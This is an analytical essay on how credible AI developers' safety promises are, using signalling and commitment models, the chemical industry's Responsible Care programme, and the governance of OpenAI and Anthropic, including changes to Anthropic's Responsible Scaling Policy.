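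Let *x* be the safety of a new AI system, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Only the developer knows *x*. It sends a report to a public body, which then chooses *y*, how freely the developer may release the system. The public body wants *y* to equal *x*, and its loss is (*y* − *x*)². The developer wants *y* to be higher, at *x* + *b*, and its loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)², where *b* measures the conflict between them. The public body knows *b* but can't check the report.

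The public body can't rely on exact reports. If it believed them, a developer whose system has a safety of 0.5 would report 0.5 + *b*. The public body would learn to subtract *b*, the developer would add more to compensate, and the reports would soon carry no information.

Vague reports can work better, because a developer that exaggerates has to claim a much higher category and may get more permission than it wants. Suppose *b* = 0.1 and there are two possible reports, "low" for systems with a safety below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The public body sets the permission level at the average safety of the systems in the reported category, which is 0.15 for low and 0.65 for high. A developer whose system has a safety of 0.2 wants a permission level of 0.3. It tells the truth, because a low report gets it 0.15 less than it wants and a high report gets it 0.35 more. A developer at exactly 0.3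 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two permission levels, so it is indifferent between the reports.

This last condition determines where the boundaries lie for any *b*. Suppose two categories meet at *a*, the lower one with width *d* and the upper one with width *e*. The public body's responses are *a* − *d*/2 and *a* + *e*/2. Their midpoint must be *a* + *b*, the response a developer at the boundary wants, so *e* = *d* + 4*b* and each category is 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *N* categories, the lowest of width *d*, the widths add up to *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *d* must be positive, *N* categories are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

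| Conflict *b* | Most reports possible | Safety range each report covers | Permission granted | Cut in public body's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | 0.50 | 0% |

The last column compares the public body's average loss with its average loss if it heard nothing. When *b* is 0.25 or more, the developer can say nothing believable, but with a smaller conflict even two crude categories remove most of the loss. So ignoring everything an interested party says would be a mistake.

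The table gives the largest possible number of reports, but the parties may settle on fewer. Any smaller number can also be stable, including one, according to a theorem in lecture slides from Columbia University. If the public body ignores everything developers say, developers have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the public body is then right to ignore them. A cynical public body can therefore lose information that a less cynical one would have received.

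The model also assumes that too much permission would hurt the developer, perhaps because an accident would ruin it. A developer that always wanted as much permission as possible would call every system safe, even if its other disagreements with the public were small.

The weight a developer gives to others' interests affects what it can credibly convey. Suppose the level of permission that best serves a developer's private interest is *B* above the safe level, and the developer gives the public body's loss a weight of *w* relative to its own. It then behaves like a developer with a conflict of *B*/(1 + *w*). If *B* is 0.1, moving from no concern for outsiders (*w* = 0) to full impartiality (*w* = 1) halves the conflict to 0.05, which allows a third report. Even an impartial developer can't make exact reports believable, because it still counts its own interests.

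### Statements against interest

The categories are narrowest where the developer has the least to gain. At *b* = 0.1, a report of low safety places the system within a range 0.3 wide, while a report of high safety leaves a range 0.7 wide. A developer with a very safe system would never call it unsafe, so the public body can rely on bad news more than on reassurance. American courts reason similarly when they admit certain second-hand statements on the grounds that a reasonable person would not have said something so damaging to themselves unless it were true.

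To apply this lesson, a listener has to know the speaker's interest. A developer that warns that its technology is dangerous may lose customers and attract regulation. But it may also impress investors with the technology's power, or hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A specific admission, for example that a named model failed a named test, is harder to explain by such motives than a general warning about AI.

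OpenAI's sentence about its duty to humanity describes the company's motives, not any particular system. In the model's terms, it resembles a claim that *b* is close to zero. Such a claim is even harder to make believable than a safety report, because every developer would like the public body to accept it. If it did, a developer with a large *b* could exaggerate just enough to get exactly the permission it wanted. So a developer with a serious conflict of interest has at least as much reason to deny having one as a developer without one.

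Developers also lose from this distrust. At *b* = 0.1, a developer's average loss is about 0.041 when it can make only two believable reports, but would be 0.01 if it could commit in advance to reporting *x* exactly. A developer that doesn't yet know how safe its system will be would therefore gain from an arrangement that stopped it from lying, even if it didn't care about the public.

One such arrangement is to let outsiders check what the developer shows them. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose that a developer can publish reliable test results or stay silent, and that the public body at first responds to silence with a permission level of 0.5. Every developer with a system safer than 0.5 will then publish. The remaining systems have an average safety of 0.25, and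 once the public body lowers its response to that level, the safer half of the remaining developers will publish too. This continues until the public body assumes that a silent developer's system is as unsafe as it could be.

This reasoning requires the public body to know that the developer has results and could publish them freely. Some developers may have a good reason not to publish, such as that the results would help someone build a weapon. Other developers can then give the same reason, so the public body can no longer assume the worst about unpublished results.

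### Pledges that cost something

A developer that can't prove anything about its system might still show what kind of company it is by sending a costly signal. This is an act that reveals something about a party's motives because a party with different motives wouldn't accept the cost. A high cost alone doesn't distinguish parties with different motives. If a careful developer and a careless one must each give $10 million to charity to earn the public's trust, and trust is worth the same to both, either both will donate or neither will.

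Suppose being trusted is worth $10 million to any developer. A pledge to test its systems thoroughly would cost a careless developer $14 million, but a careful one only $6 million, because it would do much of the testing anyway. Only the careful developer will make the pledge, so outsiders can tell the two apart. If trust were worth $20 million, both would make it, and if trust were worth $5 million, neither would. Customers and governments can therefore make a pledge less informative by rewarding it more generously. That isn't necessarily bad, because if both developers keep the pledge, the public loses information but gets more testing.

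A pledge conveys less if a careless developer can make it and then break it. The pledge then costs that developer only the expected penalty. If outsiders catch one cheat in five, and each one caught loses $10 million, the expected penalty is $2 million. If being trusted is worth $10 million, the penalty for those caught would have to be more than $50 million to deter careless developers from making the pledge.

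Costs can also differ for reasons unrelated to motive. A company with modern factories can promise low pollution cheaply, even if its managers care no more about the neighbours than other companies' managers do. This doesn't matter to an outsider who mainly wants to predict the pollution, as long as the factories stay modern.

### The chemical industry's promise

American chemical companies made a large-scale pledge of this kind in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt.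 Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments already see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

The programme had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, but it left each company to set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

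King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions that plants had to report to the US government by each chemical's toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. They found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, but so were companies whose plants were dirtier than comparable ones. An outsider should therefore have guessed that a member was slightly dirtier than a similar non-member, so something like Schmitt's maxim was true in this case. The dirtier companies had more to gain, since membership could help them argue after an accident that they had followed accepted practice.

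Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were improving too. But after the programme began, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about two.

The evidence that membership itself slowed companies' progress in cutting pollution is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the estimated gap was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The results do count against the idea that the programme made its members cut pollution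 faster than other companies.

King and Lenox also worried that such a programme can work as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. When they all sign the same code, they look alike. The same could happen with AI developers, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise to benefit humanity in such similar words that a reader could hardly tell which company made which promise.

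The chemical companies did benefit from the programme. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal, and that this harm decreased once the programme existed. Investors may have been misled, or they may have noticed a real improvement in safety.

There is some evidence of a real improvement. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of 69%. Their other method, which compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators made a company more likely to join but did not affect its accidents in any other way. That assumption is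 open to doubt, but both methods found a reduction.

The same two economists estimated in separate work that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. If both findings are right, members kept the part of the promise that served their own interests. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and damages the whole industry's reputation, while the people who live nearby bear most of the harm from routine pollution. This fits the incentives reading of the strict claim.

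### Adding inspectors

The obvious remedy is to have someone else check, and in 2002 the trade association decided to require independent audits of every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and companies had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, an early draft of the 2019 study). In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and detected no average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

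A likely reason is that the auditors examined whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, rather than how much it polluted. The programme also had less left to add, because laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Audits of management systems seem to have worked better outside Responsible Care, which modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues report in their draft that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001 found larger cuts in emissions at certified plants than at others. This may be because companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification. If the ones that choose it already intend to cut pollution, the certificate is evidence of that intention even if the audits change nothing. The chemical association required every member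 to have an audit, so a certificate was evidence of little beyond membership.

Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks on whether members comply, and to rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. Responsible Care originally had neither feature inside the programme, and the 2005 reform added only the checks.

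After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees thought it worked partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

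Rees bases his verdict on a single industry with unusual advantages. It had few companies, and they hardly competed with one another because the government regulated electricity. A company that spent an extra month on repairs didn't have to fear losing customers to a rival.

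## What binds a company to its stated purpose

American nuclear companies had a simpler reason to keep their promises to the institute. The commission behind it could shut down their plants. On the incentives reading of the strict claim, threats like this explain nearly all such behavior, because a company keeps a promise to the public only as long as doing so is profitable, whatever its managers believe.

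Even a sincere promise can fail in this way. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called this problem time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces it won't build flood defences there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they expect the government would rather pay for a dam than let a town flood, so they build on the plain and the government pays for the dam. It breaks its promise even though its aims haven't changed, because there is now a town to protect.

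An AI developer can end up in the same position. Before it has a dangerous model, promising to withhold one can help it recruit staff and reassure governments. Once it has the model, it already has the staff and the goodwill, and withholding the model would cost it revenue.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by limiting their own options. For example, an army can make its threat to stand and fight more believable by burning the bridge behind it. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right is useful because few people would lend to a company that no court could force to repay. As Schelling put it, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." OpenAI can make that kind of promise to a bank more easily than to humanity, because humanity can't take it to court.

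### When a penalty is large enough

Suppose a company would gain *G* by breaking a promise and then face a chance *p* of paying a penalty *L*. If it cares only about its own interests, it keeps the promise when *pL* is greater than *G*.

Suppose a company promises to finish safety tests before releasing a model. If it breaks the promise, it has a 50% chance of paying $2 billion, so the expected penalty is $1 billion. Skipping the tests would earn it $400 million in the first year, so it keeps the promise. If that gain doubles every year, it reaches $1.6 billion in the third year, and the company breaks the promise even though the penalty hasn't changed. In the fourth year, with the same 50% chance of paying, the penalty would have to exceed $6.4 billion to deter the company. A fine set as a share of revenue, like some in the European Union's AI Act, keeps up with a growing company better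 than a fixed sum.

Concern for outsiders can also hold a company to its promise as the gain from skipping the tests grows. If skipping them would cause outsiders an expected harm of *H*, and the company gives that harm a weight of *w*, it keeps the promise when *pL* + *wH* is greater than *G*. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and the harm is $5 billion in the first year. If the harm doubles every year along with the gain, the company keeps its promise every year. But if it has persuaded itself that the harm is half its real size, it breaks the promise in the fourth year. If the harm stays at $5 billion while the gain grows, it breaks the promise in the third year, just as a selfish company would.

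A damaged reputation can penalize a company for abandoning its stated purpose, but only if the company expects to need its reputation for a long time. At an interest rate of 10%, a reputation that brings in $100 million a year forever is worth $1 billion today. If the company counts only the next two years, because it expects AI to have transformed its market by then, the same reputation is worth about $174 million.

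### Handing over control

When penalties are too weak, the standard remedy is to give the decision to people who don't gain from breaking the promise. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so many countries let a central bank set them. American law gives the governors of the Federal Reserve 14-year terms, allows the president to remove them only for cause, and lets the bank cover its costs from its own income. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent. This doesn't prove that independence lowered inflation, since voters who hate inflation may also want an independent bank.

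Arrangements that bind an organization to its stated purpose depend on who can remove the people in control, who pays them, who can sue them, and who can amend the rules. The Federal Reserve does well on the first two, but Congress could rewrite its powers with an ordinary law.

OpenAI's original arrangement looked strong by these standards. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, the charity's board kept control of it. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI capped their profits, limiting the earliest investors to 100 times what they put in. It also advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The charity's directors chose their own successors, and most had no financial stake in the company.

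OpenAI's board used its power to fire Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recounts that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had offered them jobs. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that deal at risk.

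Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board. But if the staff had left, the board would have controlled an almost empty company while they built the same technology for an ordinary corporation. Even directors who cared only about humanity could have given in for that reason.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem. The law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that a breakdown in trust had prompted it, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. The board also gave the staff very little explanation. More employees might have supported the board if it had shown them evidence of a serious danger. Still, although the board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, he was back within a week.

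### The attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. It needed a great deal of money, and investors wanted ordinary shares. A few months later, the Japanese investor SoftBank reserved the right to cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can sue to protect a charity's assets, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. The investors got most of what they wanted in the reorganisation that October, including an end to the caps on their profits. Both the charity's control and the profit caps were early commitments, but only the charity's control, which public officials backed, survived. This is some of the best evidence against the view that investors'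 incentives decide everything, though it also suggests that the company's own good intentions were not enough.

Delaware's attorney general set several conditions besides the one about safety and security decisions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least two of the foundation's directors had to be off that board. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before significantly changing its governance.

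Having two outsiders on the foundation's board helps, but the other members may still be supervising themselves. The foundation also owns about 26% of OpenAI. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose about $2.6 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Even a director who wanted nothing for herself would therefore have what felt like a charitable reason to allow the release.

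The conditions also depend on officials who have many other duties and who answer to the voters of two American states. A person in Kenya or Indonesia who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission can write to these officials but can't make them act.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In May 2026 the court dismissed the case because he had filed too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk also owned a rival developer, xAI, and would have gained from slowing OpenAI down. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and people with a selfish motive to sue can be useful enforcers if a promise has few others.

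His defeat points to a general difficulty with enforcing a mission in court. A company usually drifts from its purpose over years, so anyone who sues at the first sign of drift has little evidence, but by the time the proof is clear, it may be too late to sue.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and chose a different arrangement. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they wanted directors to balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond it. The trust has five seats for trustees, who hold a special Class T share that lets them elect some of the company's directors. The number of directors they could elect was to increase gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

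The trustees can't sell the share and receive no profits from it, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust doesn't become poorer when the company delays a product. The directors they elect may not be insulated in the same way, as listed companies usually pay their outside directors partly in shares.

The trust has less power over the company than OpenAI's board had in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap a few weeks after Altman's return that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). It can only choose directors who might. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in the same article that the company wanted stability, but she could still imagine something like the Altman affair there.

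Whether the trust controls a majority of Anthropic's seven board seats depends on one disputed seat. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four directors. According to Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors by itself and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most board seats. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

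Suppose the founders want to release a model, but the trust's three directors want to wait. If the other three directors side with the founders, the seventh decides. The founders can block any candidate for that seat who seems too cautious, and the trust can refuse to nominate anyone who seems too compliant. If neither side gives way, the seat stays empty and the board may split three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the company listed its shares, notes that the chief executive could then break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If Anthropic has kept that rule, the founders have less reason than the trust to compromise on a candidate.

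A compromise candidate might be the most independent member of the board, since neither side could remove her alone. But trustees also have to use their powers. When loops wrote in October, the trust had still not filled one of its board seats, which had been empty since May.

### The founders' vote

Anthropic added another device when it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The seven founders own the company that holds this share, and a majority of them normally decides how to vote it. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes.

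Anthropic warned in the prospectus that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes another warning, that the structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Such warnings leave the company as free as before to break its promise, but they make the promise easier to keep because investors who lose money when the company delays a product will find it harder to claim that it misled them.

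The founders' share weakens the threat of dismissal, much as Lord Rockingham's safe seat did for Burke. The incentives reading partly relies on that threat. The share lets the founders act for the overall good, or in their own interest, without losing a shareholder vote.

NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their personal interest in the share price but won't remove it. Each has about 240 million shares and would keep 48 million, so a $10 fall would still cost each founder $480 million.

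Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension investments, objects to how much power the founders have. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, he says the structure allows "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". Shareholders sometimes push companies to protect the public. The Straits Times notes that Meta for years resisted activist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. A founder whom nobody can outvote can ignore these shareholders as easily as those who push for profit at the public's expense.

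Listing lets more shareholders sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit against the public benefit, because owning $2 million of shares is now enough. A campaign group could buy that many shares to sue, but courts would still judge the directors' decisions by a lenient test.

### Which promises Anthropic can take back

NPR reports that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. This gives each founder a veto, but it would protect the trust very little if the founders disagreed with it as a group. They have worked together for years, own similar stakes and might face the same commercial emergency, so their votes would not be independent. If they were independent, and each founder had an 80% chance of supporting a dissolution, all seven would support it only 21% of the time.

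Roberto Tallarita, who studied company sales with Bebchuk, told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a dispute over whether to delay a model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also concludes that the two groups together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain matters through a special class of shares, distributed almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more votes to people who have promised to give away some of their wealth, though they may still care how much the charities receive.

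The threat of losing such a vote may influence the trust even if it never loses one. Trustees who expect the founders to dissolve the trust if it blocks a major release may keep saving their objections for something more important.

Outsiders have little power to defend a company's stated purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites the trust's lawyers, who wrote that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The people whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect are not on this list. When loops wrote about the trust agreement in October 2026, Anthropic had not published it or a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose. Without reading these agreements, it is hard to judge how firmly they bind anyone.

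Anthropic's stated public benefit purpose is somewhat safer than the trust. Delaware companies can normally amend their purpose if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. The founders' share of the votes would supply the majority, but they would also need the board to propose the change, and the disputed seventh seat could again be decisive there.

The charitable pledges also vary in how binding they are, since a completed gift is harder to take back than a promised one. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, but that the founders have yet to give much of what they pledged. But according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, Anthropic could use the fund both to donate to charities and to support its mission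 in other ways.

The founders' voting power will also end. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The trust's share has no such end date. If the trust survives, it will then be the strongest single influence on the board, and public shareholders will elect the directors it doesn't choose.

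| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can remove | All the company's directors | Three directors, and a fourth with a committee's consent | Directors the trust doesn't elect |
| Who picks its members | Its own board | The existing trustees | Fixed group of seven, which can shrink |
| Stake in the company | About 26% | No economic rights | Over $20 billion each, mostly pledged to charity |
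| Who can sue it | Attorneys general | The company and some large stockholders | Other shareholders, if the founders abuse their control |
| How it can lose power | A change of rules, with notice to Delaware | A vote of all seven founders and most voting shareholders | Too few founders remain |

Neither company has a clearly better arrangement. OpenAI's foundation has stronger formal powers and public officials watching it, but it profits from the company's growth and has many of the same directors. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, but they control fewer directors and need the founders' consent to continue.

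### Companies without a separate guardian

Google, Meta and xAI have nothing comparable. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation in which two founders hold most of the votes. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought their company in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Boston 25 News points out that the motto wasn't legally binding.

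Meta is also a conventional company, and Mark Zuckerberg has majority control of it. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status, and it now belongs to Musk's SpaceX. Shareholders would struggle to stop Zuckerberg or Musk from putting the overall good before profit, but no trust or foundation could object on the public's behalf if either man put profit first.

This gives outsiders less reason to believe these companies' promises, but it doesn't show that they behave worse. Alphabet earns large profits from advertising, so it can afford to delay its AI work more easily than a company that has to raise money from investors. A weak guardian might do some harm if it reassures regulators who would otherwise have acted.

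### Whether money and staff defeat formal control

The main objection to all these arrangements is that voting control doesn't guarantee a company money or staff. An AI developer needs computers that cost more than almost any company can pay from its own revenue, and a few thousand employees whom its rivals would gladly hire. Even without votes, investors can refuse to buy the next issue of shares or bonds, and employees can leave. This is close to Lévesque's argument about fundraising, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 fits it fairly well.

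Anthropic's finances show how serious this dependence can be. According to thezvi, the company has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing and will need more. Many of its contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the computers. Spread evenly over ten years, the $800 billion would come to $80 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for computing it has already ordered, and its trustees can't cancel those contracts by a vote.

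But Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash in the middle of 2026, and NPR reports that it raised about $107 billion more through the listing and a private sale of shares. If it still had all of this, it could make those payments for about three years with no revenue, ignoring its other costs. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares, but they can't demand their money back from Anthropic.

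So the objection is overstated when the sacrifice is small. A developer with that much cash could delay one model for three months without running out of money, and if it refused, it couldn't claim that its investors had left it no choice. The objection becomes much more convincing as the sacrifice grows. If Anthropic decided that nobody should build more powerful models for five years, it would have to find another way to pay for its computers, and its lenders would probably object long before the trustees had to vote.

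OpenAI's charity faced a sacrifice of a similar size in 2024. Keeping the old structure would have meant giving up billions of dollars it needed to compete, and it agreed to remove the caps on profits. The attorneys general preserved the charity's control partly because the money could still be raised with that control in place. We don't know what would have happened if investors had refused to accept any charitable control.

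Employees could be an even greater obstacle. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each. An employee with an average stake would lose $4.4 million if a long delay reduced the share price by 10%. Employees would be more likely to find the arguments for release convincing, like Babcock's students reading the case from one side, and most probably wouldn't think they were defending their wealth.

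Employees can also hold a company to its promises. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI, and many of those who joined them say they did so because of its mission. Employees could leave Anthropic too if it abandoned that mission, and people with $44 million can afford to resign. A board that wanted to delay a model could appeal to these employees by explaining its reasons and showing them the evidence, which OpenAI's board failed to do. Formal control would give the board time to make its case, since nobody could release the model in the meantime.

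Staff and investors will also want to know what competitors plan to do. A three-month delay hurts a developer much less if its rivals are waiting too, but neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's foundation can make other companies wait.

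## Safety commitments that depend on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew this promise, probably the best-known safety commitment in the industry. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones kept going, the world could end up less safe.

According to this argument, the overall good can require a developer to keep up with its rivals. If so, a developer that gave outsiders' interests the same weight as its own might behave much like one that ignored them, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

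### The pledge and its exceptions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. More dangerous models required stricter security and testing. Anthropic promised to stop training such models or delay their release if it became able to build them before it could meet the requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its computing contracts have since made a long pause much harder to afford.

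In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out loosening its restrictions on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen the restrictions only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

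In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The exception grew in the second version, from October 2024. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also have to press the American government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this made the whole pledge conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people went on believing the pledge was firm.

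Anthropic also relaxed a requirement in May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level. It stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing one. That may well be correct, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the change was justified or merely convenient.

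### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes a new argument based on a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not restraining itself, though all would be better off if all showed restraint. It argues that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

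Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also expected to need some protections that a single company couldn't achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

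The policy now has separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its own development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

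Three further promises depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
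| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

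Anthropic changed the policy in response to a situation in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. None of these promises requires a delay in that situation, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A single careless competitor is enough to release it from the second promise. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it concedes that it will often know too little to tell which situation it is in.

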